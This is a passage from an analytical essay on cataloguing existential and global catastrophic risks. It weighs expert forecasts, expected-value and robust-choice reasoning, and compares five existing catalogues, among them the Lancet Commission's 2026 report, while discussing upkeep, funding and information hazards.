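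Ten minutes is too short to define each measure, agree on how thoroughly people would carry it out, or check whether two measures overlap. An expert who says that "international cooperation" would cut a risk by 20% may be imagining anything from a hotline to a world government. The results are best treated as rough first estimates for the column.

A more careful approach is to ask about a specific event under stated conditions. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI language models reached several levels of ability, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how the risk in 2028 would change if people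 adopted various safeguards. The difference between the forecasts with and without a safeguard is P₀ − Pₐ, the quantity a catalogue needs. These forecasts are still opinions, and an epidemic that kills 100,000 people is very far from extinction. A safeguard might also stop ordinary attackers but do little about the few who could cause a much larger disaster.

### Guesses, tiny probabilities and future lives

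The most obvious objection to this calculation is that its estimates of the interventions' effects are guesses. Baum and Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute partly to carry out such analysis, yet its paper *The Role of Risk and Decision Analysis in Global Catastrophic Risk Reduction* acknowledges that the analysis is much harder in practice than in principle. A planner can at least calculate how wrong a guess would have to be to change the decision. In the worked example with the AI risk at 3%, AI safety and resilience remain the best pair as long as safety research removes more than 5.6% of that risk, so the assumed 10% could be almost twice the true figure without changing the decision.

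A second objection is that expected value lets tiny probabilities dominate. Baum and Barrett describe a choice between saving one life for certain and a one in ten billion chance of preventing human extinction. With about eight billion people alive, the second option saves 0.8 lives on average, slightly fewer than the first. If it would also save a trillion future people, the average rises to about 100. If the future is infinitely valuable, any probability above zero is enough to favour the second option. Baum and Barrett still consider the comparison an open question, because saving one person can also have lasting effects.

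Nobody can distinguish a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing extinction from no chance, or from an equally small chance of causing it. A sensible rule for planners is to compare only measures with some evidence that they help more than they harm. This would exclude some measures that work, but without it the money could go to whoever made the boldest claim about the distant future.

People also disagree about how much future lives are worth, which is part of Cremer and Kemp's objection to the field. Shulman and Thornley reply in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* that governments should do much more even if only the present generation matters, because a catastrophe could kill billions of people alive today. They recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use. They also think this approach avoids a problem with arguments based on future generations,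 which can demand more sacrifice than present people would accept.

Their reply works for the size of the budget, but not for how to divide it. Someone who counts only present people will worry about a disaster that kills half of humanity about half as much as about extinction, so the likelihood column becomes far more important. The tournament forecasts in *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth* put the chance of nuclear war causing a catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, out of 9.05% for all causes. For extinction, which the table defines as fewer than 5,000 survivors, the figures are 0.074% and 1%. Planners who agree on every forecast can therefore disagree about whether nuclear war is a major or minor part of the problem, depending on whether they count future people.

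### Robust choice

When nobody knows which ratings are right, a planner can look for a set of measures that does reasonably well under all the plausible ones. The table below compares three of the affordable pairs from the worked example in three cases. The first two cases are the ones above, with the AI risk at 3% and at 0.3%. In the third, the risk is 3% but safety research removes only 2% of it.

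| Pair | High AI risk | Low AI risk | Weak safety research | Largest shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI safety and resilience | 0.445 | 0.175 | 0.205 | 0.108 |
| Screening and resilience | 0.220 | 0.220 | 0.220 | 0.225 |
| Oversight and resilience | 0.313 | 0.205 | 0.313 | 0.132 |

The last column gives the largest difference between each pair and the best pair in the same case. AI safety and resilience fall short by at most 0.108 points, so a planner who wants to limit the worst absolute shortfall would choose that pair. A planner who looks at proportions would choose oversight and resilience, which always achieve at least 70% of the best possible reduction, while AI safety and resilience achieve only 65% if the research is weak. Robust choice therefore still requires deciding which kind of shortfall matters more. Broad interventions do better here than they did when the planner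 trusted a single set of ratings, because oversight doesn't depend on safety research working.

The planner should also test whole sets of ratings from the same source, because the choice depends on how the risks compare with each other. In a single tournament table, superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.38% from AI and 0.012% from disease. If the planner adopts only the AI figure and keeps the example's 0.5% for disease, the result resembles the low case, where screening and resilience are the best choice. If the planner adopts both figures, AI safety and resilience are again the best choice, whether nanotechnology stays at 0.2% or is left out. Combining one forecaster's number for AI with another's for pandemics can therefore give an answer that neither would support.

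Resilience is in every pair in the table, which suggests buying it first. The planner can buy it now for 4 and keep the other 6, which is enough for AI safety, oversight or screening once the ratings improve. Waiting is risky if the danger is close, and the plan depends on the price of oversight. If oversight cost 4, it would replace resilience whenever the AI risk was high and safety research worked, so the planner should get a firm price for oversight before spending anything.

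## The catalogues made so far and what held them back

Nobody has published a catalogue with every column filled in, so a planner has nowhere to look up real figures for the budget calculation. The five projects that have come closest differ in how the compilers chose the entries, what they rated, whether they matched interventions to risks, and how many of the three technologies they included.

### The Global Challenges Foundation's twelve risks

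The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation, published *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* in February 2015. Dennis Pamlin managed the project, and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute wrote the chapter on the risks. They reviewed the literature and the organisations working on global risks, and held workshops at the institute and at the London office of Munich Re, which insures other insurers.

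They wanted risks whose worst outcome is so bad that the loss is infinite for practical purposes. They left a danger out for any of three reasons:

- Its impact is too limited, as with tsunamis and chemical pollution.
- Nobody can do anything useful about it, as with a nearby gamma-ray burst.
- Another entry already covers it. Population growth, for instance, makes climate change and ecological damage worse but has no large direct impact of its own.

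Twelve risks remained, in four groups.

| Group | Risks |
| --- | --- |
| Current | Extreme climate change, nuclear war, ecological catastrophe, global pandemic, global system collapse |
| Natural | Major asteroid impact, supervolcano |
| Emerging | Synthetic biology, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence, unknown consequences |
| Policy | Future bad global governance |

The list has an entry for each of the three technologies, and it also has counterparts to three rows that are easy to forget. "Unknown consequences" resembles the row for unforeseen risks, "global system collapse" the row for combined shocks, and bad governance could include lasting tyrannies that people survive.

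The rule about countermeasures suits a report meant to prompt action, but it makes the list less useful as a measure of total danger. Whether people can do anything about a risk can change, and that information belongs in the intervention columns. The same rule would have excluded asteroids before anyone had rockets. Keeping a row with empty intervention cells takes little work, and researchers can see from it where a new idea would be especially welcome.

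Pamlin and Armstrong thought that none of the twelve risks was likely to have an infinite impact directly, and that some physically could not. But each could make social and ecological systems unstable, after which the damage could continue until nothing was left to save. This separates the chance of crossing a threshold from what happens afterwards, much as the catalogue separates likelihood from extinction odds. *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* also has causal charts, which serve the same purpose as the pathway column, and a chapter on relations between risks. It gives examples of practical action already under way but does not estimate how far that action lowers a risk.

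The probabilities were rough. Pamlin and Armstrong called them placeholders and planned to replace them in the next phase using expert elicitation, fault trees or simulations, depending on the risk. The foundation still publishes on the subject, but *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (Rockström, Denton and colleagues, 2025) covers only five topics: climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making and near-Earth asteroids. Biological weapons could fall under weapons of mass destruction, but neither synthetic biology nor nanotechnology has its own heading, and the report does not show how their ratings have changed since 2015.

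### Turchin's two maps

In 2015 the researcher Alexey Turchin published a map of the ways humanity could die out and a separate map of plans to prevent it. He aimed for breadth and included all three technologies. A long list of scenarios is more useful than a short one for checking whether another list has missed something.

The drawback of separate maps is that a reader can find a danger on one and a plan on the other, but has to work out alone whether the plan acts on that danger. Joining the maps in a grid of 100 scenarios and, say, 30 plans would create 3,000 cells. At ten minutes a cell, one person would need 500 hours to fill it.

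Most of those cells would be empty, since a plan to deflect asteroids does nothing about a virus. A compiler could therefore start by grouping scenarios that need the same remedy, for example with the grid of critical systems that Avin and colleagues drew. Sorting 100 scenarios into ten groups would cut the work to 300 cells, or 50 hours, but it would lose some accuracy because scenarios in one group can still need different measures.

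### The integrated assessment

Of the five projects, the one Baum and Barrett planned at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute is closest to the catalogue described here. It would have rated all global catastrophic risks and the actions against them together, including how they interact.

The institute's researchers finished the method and some parts of the catalogue. Barrett and Baum drew the fault tree for superintelligence but left out the probabilities. Umbrello and Baum examined molecular manufacturing without estimating the odds of extinction. Barrett compared an asteroid programme with a food stockpile, using a model he called notional. These papers are among the most useful on their subjects, but nobody could combine their results, because they don't rate the same things in the same units.

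Part of the difficulty was the ambition to model how risks interact, which requires conditional probabilities that nobody has. A table of separate risks can be useful even when half of it is guesswork. Barrett had advised starting broad and shallow, but the published papers covered a few entries in detail, and nobody has yet made a rough assessment of the whole table.

### RAND's assessment for Congress

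Congress largely chose the entries for the 2024 assessment by Willis and colleagues at RAND. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act lists nuclear war, severe pandemics, threats from emerging technologies, abrupt and drastic climate change, supervolcanoes, and collisions with asteroids or comets. RAND's six entries match these closely, with artificial intelligence in place of emerging technologies.

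Molecular manufacturing therefore has no entry, and synthetic biology can appear only under pandemics. That category would fit an engineered disease reasonably well, but not a mirror bacterium that damaged crops and soil.

RAND found that global catastrophic risk has been increasing overall in recent years and will probably keep increasing in the coming decade. The exceptions are supervolcanoes and asteroids, which people do nothing to make more frequent. For dividing a budget, though, the size of a risk is more informative than its trend. A risk that doubles from 0.01% to 0.02% is a fiftieth the size of one that stays at 1%.

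The assessment also considers how to monitor and mitigate the risks. Under the Act, the detailed plans come later, when federal emergency planners must write a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe. That strategy would deal mainly with response and resilience, which offer little protection against a hostile superintelligence.

### The Lancet Commission

*The Lancet* announced its Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health in December 2022. Christopher Murray, one of its two chairs, directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. IHME (2022) described a search for strategies common to several threats and hoped for results by the end of 2024. The Commission presented its report in Berlin on 11 October 2026. The Commission has 37 members according to Correio do Estado's *Especialistas identificam 17 ameaças catastróficas à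 saúde humana*, though some other outlets say 35.

The Lancet Commission defines threats as the largest causes of future health loss that policy can reduce, according to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*. This definition covers diseases, habits and social conditions as well as disasters. Kopalnia Wiedzy's *„The Lancet” o zagrożeniach stojących przed ludzkością* reports that the Commission sorted 331 items into four tiers.

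| Tier | Items |
| --- | --- |
| Threats that could cause human extinction by 2100 | 2 |
| Major catastrophic threats | 15 |
| Other significant risks | 99 |
| Wider background problems | 215 |

The top tier contains nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI. The next tier includes smoking, air pollution, low educational attainment and naturally occurring pandemics. Each threat in this second tier could cause the loss of more than a billion years of healthy life by 2100, and RMF24's *Oto największe zagrożenia zdrowotne XXI wieku* equates a billion years with two Covid-19 pandemics.

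The unit is the disability-adjusted life year, which stands for one year of healthy life lost to early death, illness or disability. For each threat the Commission compared a plausible worst course of events up to 2100 with a plausible best one:

avoidable loss = healthy years lost in the worst case − healthy years lost in the best case

The news reports give several of the results.

| Threat | Avoidable loss by 2100, in billions of healthy years |
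| --- | --- |
| Obesity, with poor diet and inactivity | 23.1 |
| Malicious use of AI | 10.4 |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 |
| Warming of 4.4 °C instead of about 1.8 °C | 1.89 |
| Collapse of international health aid | Up to 1.5 |

RMF24 puts the world's total burden of disease and injury from 2025 to 2100 at as much as 246 billion healthy years lost. The figure for AI equals about 4% of that. Readers can't add up the rows because the threats overlap. For example, poor education contributes to smoking, and war to malnutrition. The Commission doesn't rank the threats or compare their probabilities, as Infobae's *La humanidad todavía tiene capacidad de actuar* (2026) explains.

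### What a healthy life year leaves out

A common unit lets a finance minister compare nuclear war with tobacco, a comparison none of the other four projects attempted. But it merges the two probability columns, and nobody can separate them afterwards. Suppose that in an extinction ten billion people would lose an average of 40 healthy years each, or 400 billion in all. An avoidable loss of 10.4 billion healthy years could then mean either that good policy lowers the chance of extinction by 2.6 percentage points, or that it lowers the chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity by 26 points and leaves the chance of extinction unchanged.

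The nuclear figure has the same problem. Correio do Estado reports that prevention could avoid about 133 million deaths. The Commission's method suggests that this is an average over the chance of war, rather than the toll of any particular war. Prevention would avoid the same number of deaths on average if it made a war and famine that killed four billion people about 3.3 percentage points less likely.

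Counting losses in healthy years also makes extinction look only slightly worse than a disaster that kills 90% of humanity. On the same assumptions, such a disaster would destroy 360 billion healthy years, and killing the remaining tenth would add only a ninth to that loss. Parfit argued that everything humanity might do afterwards depends on that remaining tenth. The Commission partly corrects for this by putting the extinction threats in their own tier, but its figures within that tier stop at 2100.

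The evidence behind the AI number is thin. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* reports that the forecasters who worked with the Commission differed widely on the risk of an AI catastrophe. The estimates are theoretical, because nobody has yet used AI to cause harm on a global scale. The obesity figure, by contrast, continues trends that researchers have measured for decades. Two numbers in the same column can therefore deserve very different amounts of trust, and readers can't tell this from the column alone.

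### Where the Commission put engineered disease

The entry called "malicious use of AI" covers more than malicious use. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* quotes passages on several risks, including AI-designed biological weapons, autonomous nuclear weapons, ransomware aimed at hospitals and banks, and loss of control over an AI that sets itself harmful goals. This last risk does not require a malicious human, and controlling who has access to the system would not be enough to prevent it.

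The full list of 17 in NDTV's *Lancet Identifies 17 Global Threats To Human Health, Urges Governments To Act* has an entry for naturally occurring pandemics but none for engineered ones. It covers an engineered disease only if somebody used AI to design it, which leaves out laboratory accidents and state bioweapons made without AI. Those cases may appear among the 314 items in the lower tiers, but they are at least as capable of killing a large share of humanity as several of the top 17 threats.

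The boundary between AI and nuclear war has the opposite problem, because the entries overlap. The Commission lists "AI deployment of nuclear weapons" as one way nuclear conflict could begin, and it lists autonomous nuclear weapons under AI. Unless its modellers assigned that pathway to one entry, the two figures count it twice. The rule proposed earlier would solve both problems by putting each pathway in the row for whatever people would have to stop.

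Molecular manufacturing is not among the 17. According to RMF24, the Commission also left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because they are so unlikely this century. The CSIS podcast episode *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME* describes mirror life as too early to include. The Commission could have recorded a low probability as a rating, but "too early" means that nobody can rate mirror life yet, so readers can't infer anything about the danger from its omission.

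The Commission recommends health systems that are ready for several threats, more investment in innovation, and regular monitoring of risks. These could help with many of the listed risks. The avoidable loss shows the total possible gain from better policy, but it doesn't attribute the gain to individual interventions or compare it with their costs. A government that accepted the 10.4 billion figure for AI still couldn't tell from it whether to fund safety research, DNA screening or a treaty.

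### The five side by side

| Catalogue | Basis for the entries | What it rates | Interventions | The three technologies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* | Potentially infinite impact, and a known way to help | Rough probabilities | Examples, without measured effects | All three |
| Turchin's maps | As many routes to extinction as possible | No common scale | On a separate map | All three |
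| Integrated assessment | All global catastrophes, in the plan | A few parts | Two compared, in a notional model | AI and nanotechnology, in separate papers |
| RAND | Close to the list in the Act | Risks and their direction | Mitigation, with detailed plans left to a later strategy | AI; synthetic biology only through pandemics |
| Lancet Commission | Extinction, or over a billion healthy years | Avoidable loss of healthy years | A general agenda | AI; synthetic biology only through AI, in the top tiers |

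The two lists with an entry for molecular manufacturing both date from 2015. The newer projects had the backing of a legislature or a leading journal, but they covered only dangers that officials and doctors already recognise. More support has therefore not produced a more complete list, at least for new technologies.

### Risks without precedents

Compilers have no past human extinctions to count, and for molecular manufacturing and superintelligence they have no smaller disasters to count either. The Lancet Commission used the availability of data for modelling as one of its tests for including a threat. That test is reasonable for a forecast of disease, but in a catalogue of existential risks it would tend to exclude the newest dangers, which have had the least time to produce data.

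A risk can sometimes be assessed without a precedent. *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* recounts how Edward Teller, a physicist on the project to build the first nuclear bomb, made rough calculations suggesting that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end human life. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the project, halted it to have the calculations checked. The resulting document, LA-602, concluded that Teller was wrong, though it recommended further work. The physics of the reaction could largely settle the question without evidence from past cases.

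The same approach could work for parts of the present catalogue. Chemistry limits what self-copying machines could feed on and how fast they could grow, and ecologists can test how a mirror molecule behaves in soil. Calculation helps much less with predicting what a terrorist will attempt or what goals an AI will have.

Near misses can fill some of the gap. Common Dreams quotes the Commission's count of 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. None of the close calls led to a nuclear war. If each had carried an independent 10% chance of war, the chance of all 21 passing safely would have been 0.9²¹, or about 11%. A much higher chance per close call is therefore hard to believe, but 21 close calls are too few to show that the true chance was small.

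Cataloguers can include a risk without good data. They can list the extinction odds for mirror life as "unknown" and explain why, and a planner can act on that by paying for research or limiting the riskiest experiments.

### Experts who know one field

No one is an expert on viruses, nanofactories and machine learning at once. If specialists each rate the risk from their own field, nobody can tell whether a biologist's 1% and a computer scientist's 10% reflect a real difference in risk or different ways of estimating it. Specialists may also overestimate the danger from their own field, or they may be the only people who understand why it is dangerous.

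The 2015 and 2026 catalogues dealt with this by drawing on people from different fields. *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* thanks Drexler, the virus researcher Nathan Wolfe, the publisher of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and an actuary at Munich Re, among others, for their help. The Lancet Commission brought together specialists in health, economics, security, governance and technology.

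Mixed panels help to catch omissions, but whoever convenes them still influences the list. A medical journal's top 17 risks include high blood pressure and alcohol. Pamlin and Armstrong worked with a foundation concerned with global cooperation, and included bad governance among their twelve risks. Both choices were reasonable given each project's purpose, but differences between the lists reflect the conveners as much as the risks.

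It would be better if specialists estimated the steps they know about and a small central group set the thresholds and periods, decided which row each shared pathway belongs in, and questioned any rating that seemed inconsistent with the others. The group could also ask a few generalists to rate every row. If biologists and generalists agreed about pandemics but gave estimates for AI that differed tenfold, the table could include both figures.

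Specialists would have to give up some control over their own rows. An AI researcher may think that AI-designed pathogens belong with AI, and a virologist may object to a threshold that excludes most real epidemics. The central group would have to settle such disputes in writing, because a planner can compare the rows only if all the specialists followed the same rules.

### Ratings that go out of date

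The Lancet Commission worked for almost four years. In that time AI systems reached gold-medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad, and scientists issued their warning about mirror life. An estimate made at the start would have been out of date by publication.

Official timetables are slower still, because the 2022 Act requires a new assessment only once every ten years. RAND's assessment came out in 2024, before the warning about mirror life that December. If the government keeps to the minimum, the next assessment won't appear until the 2030s, and some estimates put the first mirror organism as early as the middle of that decade.

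Reviewing every risk more often wastes effort on those that change slowly. Asteroid risk, for example, barely changes within a lifetime, apart from new discoveries about particular asteroids. Reviewing every row of a twelve-row catalogue every three months would take 48 reviews a year. Reviewing AI every three months, synthetic biology every six months, molecular manufacturing once a year and each of the other nine rows every three years would take 4 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 10 reviews a year.

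Some events should also prompt an immediate review, because a new kind of attack, a major accident or an experiment that passes a milestone could change a rating long before the next scheduled review. The compilers should choose these triggers in advance. Otherwise, people who like the existing rating could argue after an event that it wasn't important enough to justify a review. Each rating also needs a date, so that a planner doesn't mix this year's figure for AI with one from 2015.

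CSIS reports that the Commission wants a rolling review every year. The Act requires an assessment only every ten years, but even a yearly review may be too slow for AI.

Frequent revision has its own drawback, because a government could not base a five-year programme on an AI rating that changed with every new model. The compilers could address this by publishing the current estimate alongside its range over the past few years. A programme that looks worthwhile across that whole range doesn't have to stop because the latest figure has dropped.

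### Nobody paid to keep the list

Researchers published about 10 studies of existential and global catastrophic risk in 2010 and about 150 in 2023, an average increase of about 23% a year. The field is still tiny relative to the problem. If those 150 studies were spread evenly over twelve risks, each risk would have about a dozen, and most would not address how well an intervention works.

Upkeep is also unattractive work, because researchers build careers on new findings and donors tend to like projects with an end. Checking that last year's figure for supervolcanoes still holds produces no new finding and has to be repeated. Many existing catalogues therefore depend on a few committed people, such as Turchin with his maps or Aird with his database of estimates, and go out of date when those people move on to something else.

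Work on ordinary disease shows that a permanent catalogue is possible. IHME already maintains estimates of illness and death around the world, and the Commission used the institute's forecasting system to produce projections for 204 countries and territories, covering threats with enough historical data. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is another model, since governments created it to assess the evidence on one global risk repeatedly.

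Neither IHME nor the climate panel could simply take over the catalogue. IHME's methods depend on records of past illness, which don't exist for superintelligence. The climate panel works by wide agreement, and its members might find it hard to agree on an entry saying that some of them are preparing biological weapons. The Lancet Commission's proposal for a global monitoring system is the closest to a plan, but the system would need money and an organisation to host it. If it kept the Commission's present list, it would track changes in obesity closely but might not monitor laboratories that try to make machines atom by atom.

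Funders will also have an interest in the ratings. A government may prefer a low rating for its own weapons, an AI company a low rating for its products, and a donor a high rating for the cause it already supports. Several funders with different interests would be safer than one. The staff should publish the reasons for each change and any dissent, so that outsiders can see whether a rating changed soon after a funder complained.

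Even a well-kept list may not lead to action. According to the Commission's report, people in public health have often known about a threat and had a plan, yet still failed to act. CNN quotes the report's call for institutions "that foster collaboration and accountability". One modest step towards this would be to name an agency in each row of a catalogue and record what that agency has done since the last review.

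### Information hazards

A catalogue has to describe how catastrophes could happen, which might help a reader who wants to cause one. This is an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information. Turchin offered prizes for improving his maps with new ways to prevent extinction, but not for new ways to cause it. A public prize for new risks would have paid people to think up attacks and post them where anyone could read them.

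A catalogue can't fully follow his rule, though it makes sense for a contest on the open internet. Nobody will pay for a defence against a danger they have never heard of, but a detailed description of a defence often reveals the attack. Whether to publish depends largely on whether a defence is possible. Suppose that publishing a pathway leads to 20% more attempts but lets defenders halve the chance that an attempt succeeds. The risk falls to 1.2 × 0.5, or 60% of its earlier level. If nobody can build a defence, publication raises the risk by 20%.

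How much it is safe to publish about a danger also depends on how soon someone could misuse the information. The long technical report on mirror life could in principle interest someone who wanted a weapon, but an attacker could do little with it for years, which gave governments and funders time to restrict the work. It would be reckless to be equally open about a pathogen that a skilled student could make next month.

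The columns also differ in how much they would help an attacker. An estimate of the chance of a biological catastrophe would not help an attacker in the laboratory. The pathway column is the most dangerous, especially for synthetic biology, where a published sequence or method could provide most of what an attacker lacks. The intervention columns can also do harm if they reveal which suppliers fail to screen their orders. The danger is smaller for molecular manufacturing at present, since even the leading laboratory can place only a few dozen atoms.

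Compilers can therefore publish the ratings and a general account of each pathway, and keep the details in a version for people with a reason to see them. "A group releases a pathogen that resists existing vaccines" is enough for a planner choosing between respirators and screening. People could report new risks privately, as they report security flaws to software companies before the companies publish a fix. A relevant expert would then decide what to add to the public version.

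Secrecy makes errors harder to find. Grilo could spot the contradiction in the Metaculus forecasts only because they were public. If only a few cleared experts could examine the reasoning behind a rating, a mistake might last for years, and an official who wanted a bigger budget could cite the need for caution to avoid revealing a weak argument. The restricted version therefore needs reviewers who are independent of the compilers and their funders, and the public version should mark its omissions.
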